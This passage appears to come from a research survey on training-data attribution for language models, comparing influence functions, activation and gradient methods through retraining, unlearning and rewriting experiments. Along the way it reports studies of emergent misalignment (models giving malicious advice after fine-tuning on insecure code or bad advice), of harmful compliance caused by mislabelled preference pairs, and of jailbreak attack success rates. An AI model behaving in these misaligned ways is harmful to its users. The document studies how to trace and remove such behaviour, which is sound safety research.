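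The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that a group of related examples often has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. The harmful-data experiment is consistent with this. Llama complied with about 90% of harmful requests whether it was trained on 20 harmful examples alone or on those 20 mixed with 230 harmless ones, so the effect seems to have been close to its ceiling, and removing one harmful example might have made no visible difference.

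The opposite can also happen. One critique might state that people may rely on promises, and another might explain that this friend had turned down other plans. If the judgment changes only when both are present, removing either one removes the whole effect. The two individual effects then add up to twice the joint effect.

### Disagreement between methods

If different methods gave the same ranking, we might trust it more despite these problems. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. For every query, each method scored the same 1,000 training documents.

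Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text-embedding methods was negligible. This held across models and datasets. The full rankings from gradient similarity and from the influence function also hardly agreed, even though their formulas differ only in the inverse Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within a family they often could, with accuracies above 75%, and Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on such comparisons even when their full rankings do not match. But their test fits a separate coefficient for each query, and the coefficient can be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would predict each other perfectly. Accurate prediction alone doesn't show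 whether two methods agree that a critique raised or lowered support for a judgment.

Some of the disagreement came from features that have little to do with a document's subject. Keyword methods often matched repeated phrases in the prompts. Gradient and activation methods tended to group answers by behaviour, sometimes placing refusals next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. Self-written critiques are likely to share a template, so a keyword method could rank them by the template's stock phrases.

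The comparison cannot show which method is right, because Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain the models without the top-ranked documents. But it does mean that developers who chose different methods could give quite different accounts of the promise critiques.

### Are groups and averages easier?

Defenders of attribution can reply that developers want to know which kinds of critique changed the model's stance, not the effect of a single critique, and that they measure that stance over many questions. Averaging over critiques of the same kind and over questions should reduce noise.

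The arithmetic supports this, up to a point. If removing the 300 reliance critiques lowered support by 0.066, their proportional share of the total, the effect would be more than four times the standard deviation of 0.014 between a pair of runs, so a few seeds would be enough to confirm it. Summing estimated scores also reduces their error relative to the effect. Suppose each critique has a true effect of 0.00022 and its score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, over four times the effect. For the sum of 300 scores, the effect is 0.066 and the error is $0.001 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 0.017$, about a quarter of the effect.

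Averaging doesn't remove errors that the scores share. If the method overestimates each of the 300 by 0.0005, perhaps because they are all short, the sum is 0.15 too high. Averaging also doesn't remove the underestimate that arises when many critiques make the same point.

Encouraging but limited evidence suggests that attribution scores for groups of training examples can be stable across training runs, although stable scores can still be wrong. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the contributions of different domains of text in models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The patterns were broadly the same across seeds, except in one run where training had gone wrong. The order of the data seemed to affect the patterns somewhat more than the initial weights did.

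The tests in *Under the Influence* give more direct evidence about accuracy. Influence scores averaged over many queries favoured the sentences with the relevant pattern in most combinations of pattern, method and model size, even where the rankings for individual queries were poor. Exceptions included reflexives such as "himself" with the method that was otherwise most consistent. All the results came from a single seed. The retraining tests by Kowal and colleagues add some support, since removing large blocks of top-ranked examples made their models less "evil".

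*Under the Influence* averaged the difference between the influence scores of each correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training data. A query about promises could likewise subtract the scores for "breaking the promise was wrong" and "breaking the promise was acceptable". Whatever raises the probability of both sentences, such as general familiarity with talk about promises, would then largely cancel out.

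## Does changing the flagged examples change the behaviour?

One way to test an attribution method is to retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples. A fair test also needs a control run that removes the same number of examples at random, because a smaller training set can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing. Several research groups ran such tests in 2026. Removing the flagged examples changed some behaviours a great deal but changed others no more than removing random examples did.

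### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

The research institute AllenAI publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, so outsiders can repeat the training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after DPO training on 378,341 preference pairs. Before DPO, the model refused almost all harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied 7.63% of the time when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

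Their method looks for preference pairs that push in the same direction as this change. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the habit, they ran the new harmful response $r_1$ and a harmless response $r_0$ from the earlier checkpoint through that earlier checkpoint, and subtracted the average activations:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

They averaged the result over the prompts. A preference pair has a direction too, from its rejected response to its accepted one:

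$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-).$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels so that the rejected response became the accepted one, and reran DPO. The table shows how often the retrained model complied. The LLM judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.

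| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation difference | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by the activation method cut harmful compliance by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. The top-ranked pairs were also a plausible source of the behaviour, because they typically contained a harmful request, an accepted response that complied and a rejected response that refused. The accepted responses were chosen using GPT-4o's grades of answers from a pool of 20 models, and GPT-4o had evidently scored some harmful answers higher than refusals.

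Attribution accounts for only part of the 78% reduction, because switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered compliance, to 4.96%. Random removal gave results between 6.67% and 8.18%, which suggests that differences of about a percentage point between methods mean little, but the fall to 2.86% is well outside that range. The study covers only one behaviour in one family of models, because every test required a full DPO run.

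### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the training examples and the resulting behaviour concern different subjects. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious advice on other subjects, while models trained on secure code did not. Researchers therefore know that the insecure code examples are responsible, and can check whether an attribution method finds them.

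Rosser and Lee ran this check for a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the half of the data it ranked highest and trained again. The probe in the table is a simple classifier that separates activations on answers with the behaviour from those on answers without it. The LLM judge read every training example.

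| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation difference | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but removing the examples it flagged helped much less. This could be chance, or some of the harmful examples could do more damage than others.

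Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that some harmful examples affected a model's behaviour much more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. When they trained on only 5% of the examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which ones they chose. They repeated each retraining test with 12 seeds, so chance is a less likely explanation here.

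Their query is also useful for moral stances, since it shows how to get a gradient from a judge's scores. They sampled ten answers $y_i$ to each question $x$, had another model give each a score $s_i$, and weighted the answers' gradients by how far each score was from the average $\bar s$ for that question. In simplified form, this is

$$\nabla f \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(s_i-\bar s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

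If $s_i$ were the probability that an answer supports the judgment about promises, developers could trace the stance score itself instead of a substitute such as the log-probability of a fixed verdict.

The most influential examples differed between models. Scores from two seeds of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data worked best with OLMo's own scores. If training on the same set of critiques changed the stance of two models, different critiques in that set may have been responsible in each.

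Paulo and colleagues also tried to find out why some examples mattered more. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by those properties had less effect than selecting them by influence. The model may have learned some examples more easily, which could explain part of the difference. Training on the least influential 20% also taught it less of the bad career advice itself: the rate of bad answers in that domain fell from about 95% to just under 80%. They conclude that they cannot convincingly explain which characteristic of the data is responsible.

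### Behaviours that survived the removal

In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee used LoRA to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They started from the model after mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They chose seven ordinary chatbot behaviours that seemed to result from the fine-tuning. These included giving politically liberal answers, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

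For each behaviour, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest and retrained the model. This made refusals less common, but for most of the other behaviours no method did better than random removal. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" along with a word such as "feelings". Even deleting every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

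After Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the probe had ranked highest for ethical frameworks, the model cited such frameworks less often. But it also scored like the original model on every other behaviour, which suggests that the drop came from a bad fine-tuning run rather than from removing the examples. A fall in support for a moral judgment could have the same cause, so developers should also measure behaviours that they don't expect to change.

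When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, it still showed the liberal lean and the both-sides framing, but refusal did not increase. The increase returned when they added the examples flagged for refusal, which is good evidence that those examples caused it.

The researchers' best explanation for the other habits is that the model had already learned to write like an assistant during mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings out this assistant character and its habits. They describe these habits as elicited by fine-tuning, and behaviours like refusal as taught by it. The mid-trained model's answers often strayed from the question. When the researchers looked only at its usable answers, or started its reasoning with "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. For some behaviours, the difference disappeared.

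The experiment only roughly approximated real fine-tuning. It used 1% of the dataset, and the resulting model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version. Some of the measured behaviours may have increased only because the model answered more of the questions. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, as expected under their explanation. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the habits through a weak effect spread over all the data.

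### If the stance was already there

A moral stance could come from pre-training in the same way. Suppose our model had already learned from books and websites that breaking promises is wrong, but often gave evasive answers. Suppose also that fine-tuning mostly taught it to answer directly. The 1,000 critiques would still have caused the rise from 0.40 to 0.62, because support would have stayed at 0.40 without them. But no group of 300 would have been necessary, since the other 700 would have brought out the same view. The text that taught the model this view would be in the pre-training data, so even a perfect ranking of the critiques would not include it.

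Developers can check for this by fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint on 1,000 coding answers of similar length to the critiques. If support rises to 0.58, only the remaining 0.04 of the shift depends on anything specific to the critiques. If support stays near 0.40, the shift required something about the critiques, although this could be their tone.

There is reason to doubt that most changes in moral stance are of this kind. Bhatia and colleagues got different shifts on immigration from two general datasets, and could push a model towards support or opposition by reversing the labels on preference pairs. The model in the promise example could write critiques before it was trained on them, so it presumably behaved like an assistant already. Further fine-tuning would therefore have had less assistant behaviour to bring out than in Rosser and Lee's experiment.

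### Rewriting the flagged examples

A failed removal test can mean that the scores picked the wrong examples, or that removal is too weak an intervention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* separates these possibilities by comparing several interventions on the same examples. The researchers studied whether four models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with an influence function and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses, and did the same to random examples. Every run used the same data order.

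Deleting or upweighting the selected examples had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses worked much better. Models declined to answer more often when the rewritten responses declined, and less often when the rewritten responses answered. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On one safety benchmark, where higher scores are better, the model scored 0.792 with the unmodified training data and 0.784 after they deleted the selected examples from either end of the ranking. Replacing the responses in the top-ranked examples with refusals raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples. Replacing them with compliant responses lowered the score to 0.334 for the top-ranked examples and 0.346 for random ones,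 so the choice of examples made little difference on this benchmark. On another benchmark, the same comparison gave 0.416 and 0.631. The benefit of selecting examples by rank therefore depends on whether the new responses are refusals or compliant, and on the benchmark.

If rewriting a critique changes the behaviour, that doesn't show that the original critique had much influence. In Koh and Liang's edit formula, the effect of replacing a critique depends on the new version's influence minus the original's. Suppose the original has an influence of 0.02, and a rewritten version that excuses the broken promise has an influence of −0.60. The difference is −0.62, and nearly all of it comes from the new text, so support would fall even if the original had done almost nothing. The paper likewise treats rewriting as a test of where an intervention is effective rather than a test of the influence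 estimate. To learn what the original critique did, developers would have to remove something from it without adding an opposing message.

### Filtering almost a million examples

Removal can still work on a large scale. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data sometimes makes a model easier to trick into harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched for the examples responsible in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses, then trained four models with three seeds each. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the researchers added an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

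| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | LLM judge's 20% removed | Gradient method's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction of up to 22% in attack success rate, is the relative change for Qwen. The absolute change is 10.7 percentage points. The gradient method beat random removal for every model, even though they computed all the gradients on a separate Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. When they removed 40% of the data for the smaller Llama model, the attack success rate went back up to 39.0%, probably because this also discarded examples that had helped to keep the model safe.

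The removed examples have no obvious theme. Simple arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code were more common among them, but Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and did not test them separately. The filter also removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of the dataset that includes refusals of harmful requests. We would not have guessed from reading such examples that removing them could be part of making a model safer.

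In a separate experiment on emergent misalignment, Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of the misaligned model's harmful answers. They measured the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, up from 0.431 and 0.552 before fine-tuning on insecure code. A method that scored the promise critiques on the earlier checkpoint could therefore miss a connection that appears on the later one. The scores also did not always carry over between models: when the misaligned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers, the figure fell to 0.247, well below chance. Because they did not retrain the models in this experiment, it shows that the gradients are similar but not which examples caused the misalignment.

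### Unlearning instead of retraining

If a stance comes from pre-training, retraining usually takes too much compute. Unlearning is a test that needs less. Researchers train the finished model to get worse at chosen text, then measure what else it has lost. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) used this as an attribution method in its own right, unlearning one dataset at a time.

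In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to check scores for the pre-training data of OLMo 3 7B. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so they sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 groups by topic and format and averaged the scores within each group. They then unlearned high-scoring groups and compared the damage with that from unlearning random groups on the same topics.

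Unlearning the high-scoring groups lowered accuracy on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, by 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning random groups did (median of 72 comparisons, 95% interval 1.3 to 2.2). The extra drop was only 0.20 points on a test of science and mathematics knowledge and 0.17 on one of social-science knowledge. On a test of science reasoning, unlearning the random groups lowered accuracy slightly more. The SocialIQA result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small and concerns an ability, which may behave differently from a moral stance.

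Unlearning something also differs from never having learned it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that a behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return when the model trains on independent facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. Developers who can retrain on 1,000 critiques have little reason to rely on unlearning.

### What makes a behaviour traceable

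Rosser and Lee's distinction between taught and elicited behaviours partly explains when removing the flagged examples changes the behaviour. Their tests suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to tell users that their feelings were valid, but removing the flagged examples did not undo this. Paulo and colleagues mention the explanation that emergent misalignment occurs because bad advice strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned. If this is right, emergent misalignment is the opposite exception, an elicited behaviour that disappeared when Rosser and Lee removed all the bad advice.

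Whether removing flagged examples changes a behaviour may depend more on how many kinds of training data can produce it. Bad advice brings out the harmful persona but ordinary conversations do not, so removing the bad advice changes the behaviour. Almost any assistant-like text seems to bring out both-sides framing, so the remaining data still produces it. In OLMo 2, other preference pairs correctly favoured refusal, and these could guide the model's behaviour once the mislabelled pairs were removed.

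Even when only one kind of example matters, a method may have to find nearly all of those examples before removing them changes the behaviour much. In the earlier example of diminishing effects, only the 300 critiques about reliance matter, and the first few dozen produce most of the effect. If a method finds 240 of the 300, the remaining 60 still raise support to about 0.55. The removal test would show a fall of only 0.07, although the method had found 80% of the critiques that matter.

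It therefore helps to train one model on the flagged group alone and another on everything else. If the 300 critiques raise support to 0.62 and the other 700 leave it at 0.40, the shift can be traced to the 300. If each set raises support to about 0.60, the arguments from reliance were not necessary for the shift. The two sets may have worked through different arguments, or through something they share, such as their layout, their vocabulary or the habit of ending with a firm verdict.

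## Can an attribution score separate an argument from the way it is written?

If all 300 critiques about reliance also have an assertive tone, removing them cannot show whether the argument or the tone raised the model's support. Even exact attribution scores have the same limitation, because each score measures the effect of a whole training example.

### A model with two features

Consider a linear model that reads a passage and predicts how far it should raise support for the verdict that follows. Let $a = 1$ if the passage contains a sound argument and $t = 1$ if it has an assertive tone. The prediction and the loss are

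$$\hat y = w_a a + w_t t, \qquad L = \tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is the rise that a training text calls for. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a} = (\hat y - y)\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (\hat y - y)\,t.$$

If every training text has both the argument and the assertive tone, the gradients for their weights, $w_a$ and $w_t$, are identical. Weights that both start at zero therefore stay equal throughout training. If the targets average 0.22, training ends with $w_a = w_t = 0.11$, so the model predicts a rise of 0.11 for a mild passage with the argument and for an assertive passage without it. Putting the full 0.22 on either the argument or the tone, and 0 on the other, would fit the training texts just as well.

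The influence scores are equal too. For example, a critique with a target of 0.42 is 0.20 above the model's prediction. Every entry of the Hessian is 1, so we need a little damping $\lambda$ to invert it. The critique's influence is then $0.20/(2+\lambda) \approx 0.10$, whether the query has only the argument or only the tone. Retraining without some of the critiques would not help, because the remaining texts would still have both features and the two weights would still be equal.

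The effects of the argument and the tone can be separated only if some training texts have one without the other. Suppose 900 texts have both features and a target rise of 0.22. Another 50 have only the argument and the same target, while 50 have only the tone and a target of zero. The best fit is now $w_a = 0.22$ and $w_t = 0$. But the loss has a curvature of 1.85 in the direction that raises both weights together, and only 0.05 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Gradient descent therefore fits the sum of the weights much faster than it fits the difference between them. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sum reaches 0.22 within a few steps, but the tone's weight is still 0.066 after 20 steps and 0.009 after 100. A short fine-tuning run could leave a model partly reliant on tone even though the training data contained evidence against it.

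At the best fit, a text with both features and a target 0.20 above the prediction has an influence of 0.11 on each query. A text with only the argument and the same error has an influence of 2.05 on the argument query and −1.95 on the tone query. The scores of the 900 ordinary texts still don't distinguish the argument from the tone, so we can learn about the difference only from the 100 exceptions.

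*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives a linear example in which attribution finds the right feature. All but one of the training examples contain only the first of two features, and the remaining one contains only the second. For a test point with only the second feature, the method attributes the whole prediction to the second feature of that one example. It succeeds because no training example combines the two features. If they always occurred together in equal strength, the same calculation would split the credit evenly between them for a test point that had both.

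### Preferences from pre-training

A pre-trained network represents some features more strongly than others. Suppose it represents an assertive tone twice as strongly as an argument, so that $t = 2$ whenever the tone is present. The tone's weight then grows twice as fast and multiplies a feature twice as large. If the two always occur together, the tone accounts for 0.176 of the rise and the argument for 0.044, although nothing in the training texts favours the tone.

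The critique with a target of 0.42 now has an influence of 0.16 on the tone query and 0.04 on the argument query. These scores correctly show which feature the model relies on more. But to compute them, developers need passages that have one feature without the other, and they could instead run those passages through the model and compare its predictions.

*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) used a dataset designed to reveal which of two rules a model prefers. Each sentence is classified by whether its main verb ends in "-ing", but in 99.7% of the training sentences, the order of "the" and "a" gives the same answer. Only about 15 of the 5,000 training sentences therefore distinguish the two rules. On the test set, a model that used only the order of the articles would score 66.7%, and one that used the verb would score 100%. BERT, an early language model, averaged 75.3%, which suggests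 that it relied largely on the articles.

Different models can also learn different features from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested ten surface patterns that correlated with the answers, such as a negation in the second sentence, and found that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. So if two models trained on the same promise critiques changed their judgments by the same amount, one might have learned more from the argument and the other more from the tone.

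### Which words make an example influential?

Some attribution methods look inside training examples. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, call their approach training-feature attribution. One version takes the gradient of an example's influence score with respect to its own input,

$$\nabla_{x_i} I_f(x_i, y_i),$$

which shows how the score would change if each word's representation changed slightly. Other versions count which words recur in the most and least influential examples, or train a simple classifier to tell these two groups apart by their vocabulary.

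They tested the approach on a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews included a numerical rating, which the model used as a shortcut. Replacing the rating with a 1 in positive reviews and a 10 in negative ones changed 38% of the predictions. They then checked how often each method put a rating among its top five words. A method that treated all words in the influential examples as equally important never did. Methods that highlighted words in the test review did so for 64% or 78% of reviews, depending on the method, and training-feature attribution did so for between 48% and 99%, depending on the version.

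In a small user study, nine graduate students looked for artificial shortcuts that the researchers had planted in the training reviews, such as adjectives that appeared only in positive ones. The students found 3.7% of the shortcuts when they saw only influential examples, 31.6% when they saw highlighted test reviews, and 47.0% with training-feature attribution. Those who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early. Developers who read the 300 top-ranked critiques to look for a shared feature would face the same difficulty.

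Pezeshkpour and colleagues say their biggest caveat is the need for a good validation set, ideally with hard cases in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. For a moral judgment, these might be assertive passages with bad arguments and hesitant passages with good ones. Someone would have to write the passages and decide which arguments were good.

#### Scoring the reasons and the verdict separately

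A critique's sentences can also have scores of their own. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) deletes one sentence from a training example and measures how much the example's influence changes:

$$I_f(\text{sentence}) = I_f(z) - I_f(z \text{ without the sentence}).$$

It also splits influence by token, as Grosse and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in a text, such as formatting, closing brackets and parts of words. Developers could similarly add up the influence of verdict words, reasons and modal verbs across all the critiques.

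These scores are hard to interpret because the argument affects how much the model learns from the verdict. Suppose the model gives the word "wrong" a probability $p$ of 0.9 after reading the argument from reliance, but only 0.6 without it. The word's gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the argument is deleted. If the gradient's direction stays the same, the verdict becomes four times as influential. The argument could then get a negative score only because it made the verdict easier to predict.

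An argument and its tone can also share the same words. "She must be able to rely on his word" gives a reason and sounds firm, and deleting it removes both. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* found that overlapping words account for much of the influence in small models. For instance, "service" in a training text was strongly linked to "services" and "serving" in the query, and even full stops were strongly correlated. A high score for "rely" might therefore reflect little more than similar words in the query.

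### Comparing assertive and mild critiques

If developers suspect that a model relies on a particular feature, they can compare the influence of training examples with and without it. To test this idea, Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT to distinguish short sentences from long ones. They put "Negative." in front of 90% of the short sentences and "Positive." in front of 90% of the long ones, and swapped the two words for the rest. For a long sentence beginning with "Positive.", they compared the influence of other long sentences beginning with "Positive." to that of long sentences beginning with "Negative." If the model relied only on length, the added word should make little difference.

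They measured influence by the cosine similarity between gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. The average gap between the two groups was 0.093, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the labels. Their method, influence tuning, alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce the square of this gap:

$$J = \Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k I(z_{A_i}, z) - \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k I(z_{B_i}, z)\Big)^2.$$

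The examples $z_{A_i}$ and $z_{B_i}$ all belong to the same class as the test example $z$, but only the $z_{A_i}$ share the suspect feature with it. Influence tuning reduced the gap between the two groups to 0.035. On a test set where the added words no longer predicted length, it raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5%, while the model trained without the added words reached 85.0%. On the dataset of "-ing" verbs, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 88.2%. The gap probably measures reliance on the misleading feature, because reducing it also made the models rely less on that feature.

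For the promise critiques, developers could label each text as assertive or mild and compare how much each group influences assertive passages that reach the same verdict. This comparison would be impossible if every critique were assertive. If the mild critiques also had weaker arguments, the gap in influence would reflect both tone and argument strength.

### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

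Early results on image classifiers seemed encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. In a supplementary test of influence functions, they examined the top 1% of training images by influence (86 images) for each of 50 inputs with a spurious background. On average, 91% of these training images also had the spurious background.

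This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Adebayo and colleagues give no base rate, and background and animal always coincide in the training set they describe. A method that only retrieved other birds for a picture of a bird would also retrieve skies. The network did rely on the background, since it classified 97% of skies and bamboo forests correctly when they contained no animals. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that the influence result needs much more testing.

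*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) later considered users who don't know which shortcut to look for. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class of training images. They counted a model as reliant on such a signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. The influence rankings of reliant models differed from those of normal ones when the test images contained the signal, but gave no reliable warning when it was absent.

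The study also asked 200 people to rate on a five-point scale how strongly they would recommend a model. Those who saw influence rankings gave a median rating of 3 to both normal models and models that relied on a shortcut, whether or not they had been told what to look for. Language models may give different results, but the problem of choosing the right query still applies. If an assertive tone sways the promise model but every test question is worded neutrally, an attribution computed on those questions might not reveal the effect of tone.

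### From correlation to causal test

More recent methods search for incidental features in language models and their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Llama model fine-tuned on Tulu 3, the dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered. The model sometimes answered ordinary questions with code when the questions used elaborate, formal vocabulary.

The search for the cause began with a language model listing ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. The tool TURF identified extensive code as the attribute that made the bad answer inappropriate. It then retrieved the 1,000 response attributes in the training data most similar to that one and counted the prompt attributes that came with them. Formal vocabulary appeared 831 times among these prompt attributes. The formal word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data,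 and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset.

Layout had similar effects. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks in Tulu 3, which often ask for one-word answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. A comparison Qwen model changed only slightly. A moral critique's headings, or the placement of a verdict at its end, could likewise affect behaviour in ways its writers never intended.

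TURF's counts are correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested another case by retraining. About 250 training prompts asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, and the responses corrected the mistake. The model also learned to deny true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained models with different numbers of these corrections and of correctly answered questions about true inventions. Removing corrections or adding true cases reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

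In the original data, the form of the question and its false premise always appeared together. The true cases separated them, as the 100 exceptions did in the linear model. These retraining tests covered only supervised fine-tuning. The effect also depended on other data, since false denials became less common when the researchers removed the rest of the dataset that taught the model to push back against users.

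*UNMASK* tests whether surface patterns in a text cause a classifier's answers, by editing the text instead of retraining the classifier. A language model generates candidate patterns, each written as a short code expression that is true or false of a text. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that correlate with an answer in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and another model checks the edits. If the probability of the associated answer falls significantly, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

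The test rejected some strong correlations. One combination, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. On two sets of film reviews, *UNMASK* confirmed none of the 13 features it could test, although the features it found there had average odds ratios of about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words correlate with the answer by expressing the sentiment the classifier should detect. The word "wrong" in a moral critique would similarly correlate with condemnation without being a shortcut.

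The method has limits that matter for moral arguments. It can test a feature such as how often "must" appears, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that general differences in style or topic can't be written as a true-or-false expression. An edit may also change more than its target. Because the test shows what a finished classifier responds to, developers would have to run it before and after training to see whether the critiques caused that response.

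### Choosing features to test

Attribution can therefore help developers choose which features to test in an experiment. They could compare the critiques with the highest and lowest scores, and might find that the highest-scoring ones mention reliance more often, use "must", and begin with the verdict. They could then rewrite the critiques so that only one of these features changes at a time, and retrain the model on each version. This experiment can separate the effects of features that always occur together in the original critiques, because the rewritten critiques have some of those features without the others.

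The candidates should also include a few features that attribution did not flag, since influential examples can lack the relevant property themselves, as in *Under the Influence*. These unflagged features also serve as a control. If changing them affects the model's support as much as changing the flagged features does, attribution was no better than guessing for choosing which features to test.

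## What happens when one feature of the training text is varied at a time?

A matched pair is two versions of a critique that differ in only one feature, such as whether the wording is firm ("must") or mild. Developers can train one copy of the earlier checkpoint on the firm versions and another on the mild ones. The difference in support between the two copies is then the effect of that feature, regardless of the attribution scores. It is hard to write pairs that differ in nothing else.

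### Counterfactually augmented data

Researchers who train text classifiers had run into this problem by 2019. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people edited training examples so that a different label became correct. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the editors may change only what the new label requires. Both the original and edited versions go into the training set. Words the editors left alone therefore appear equally often with both labels, so a classifier can't use them as a shortcut.

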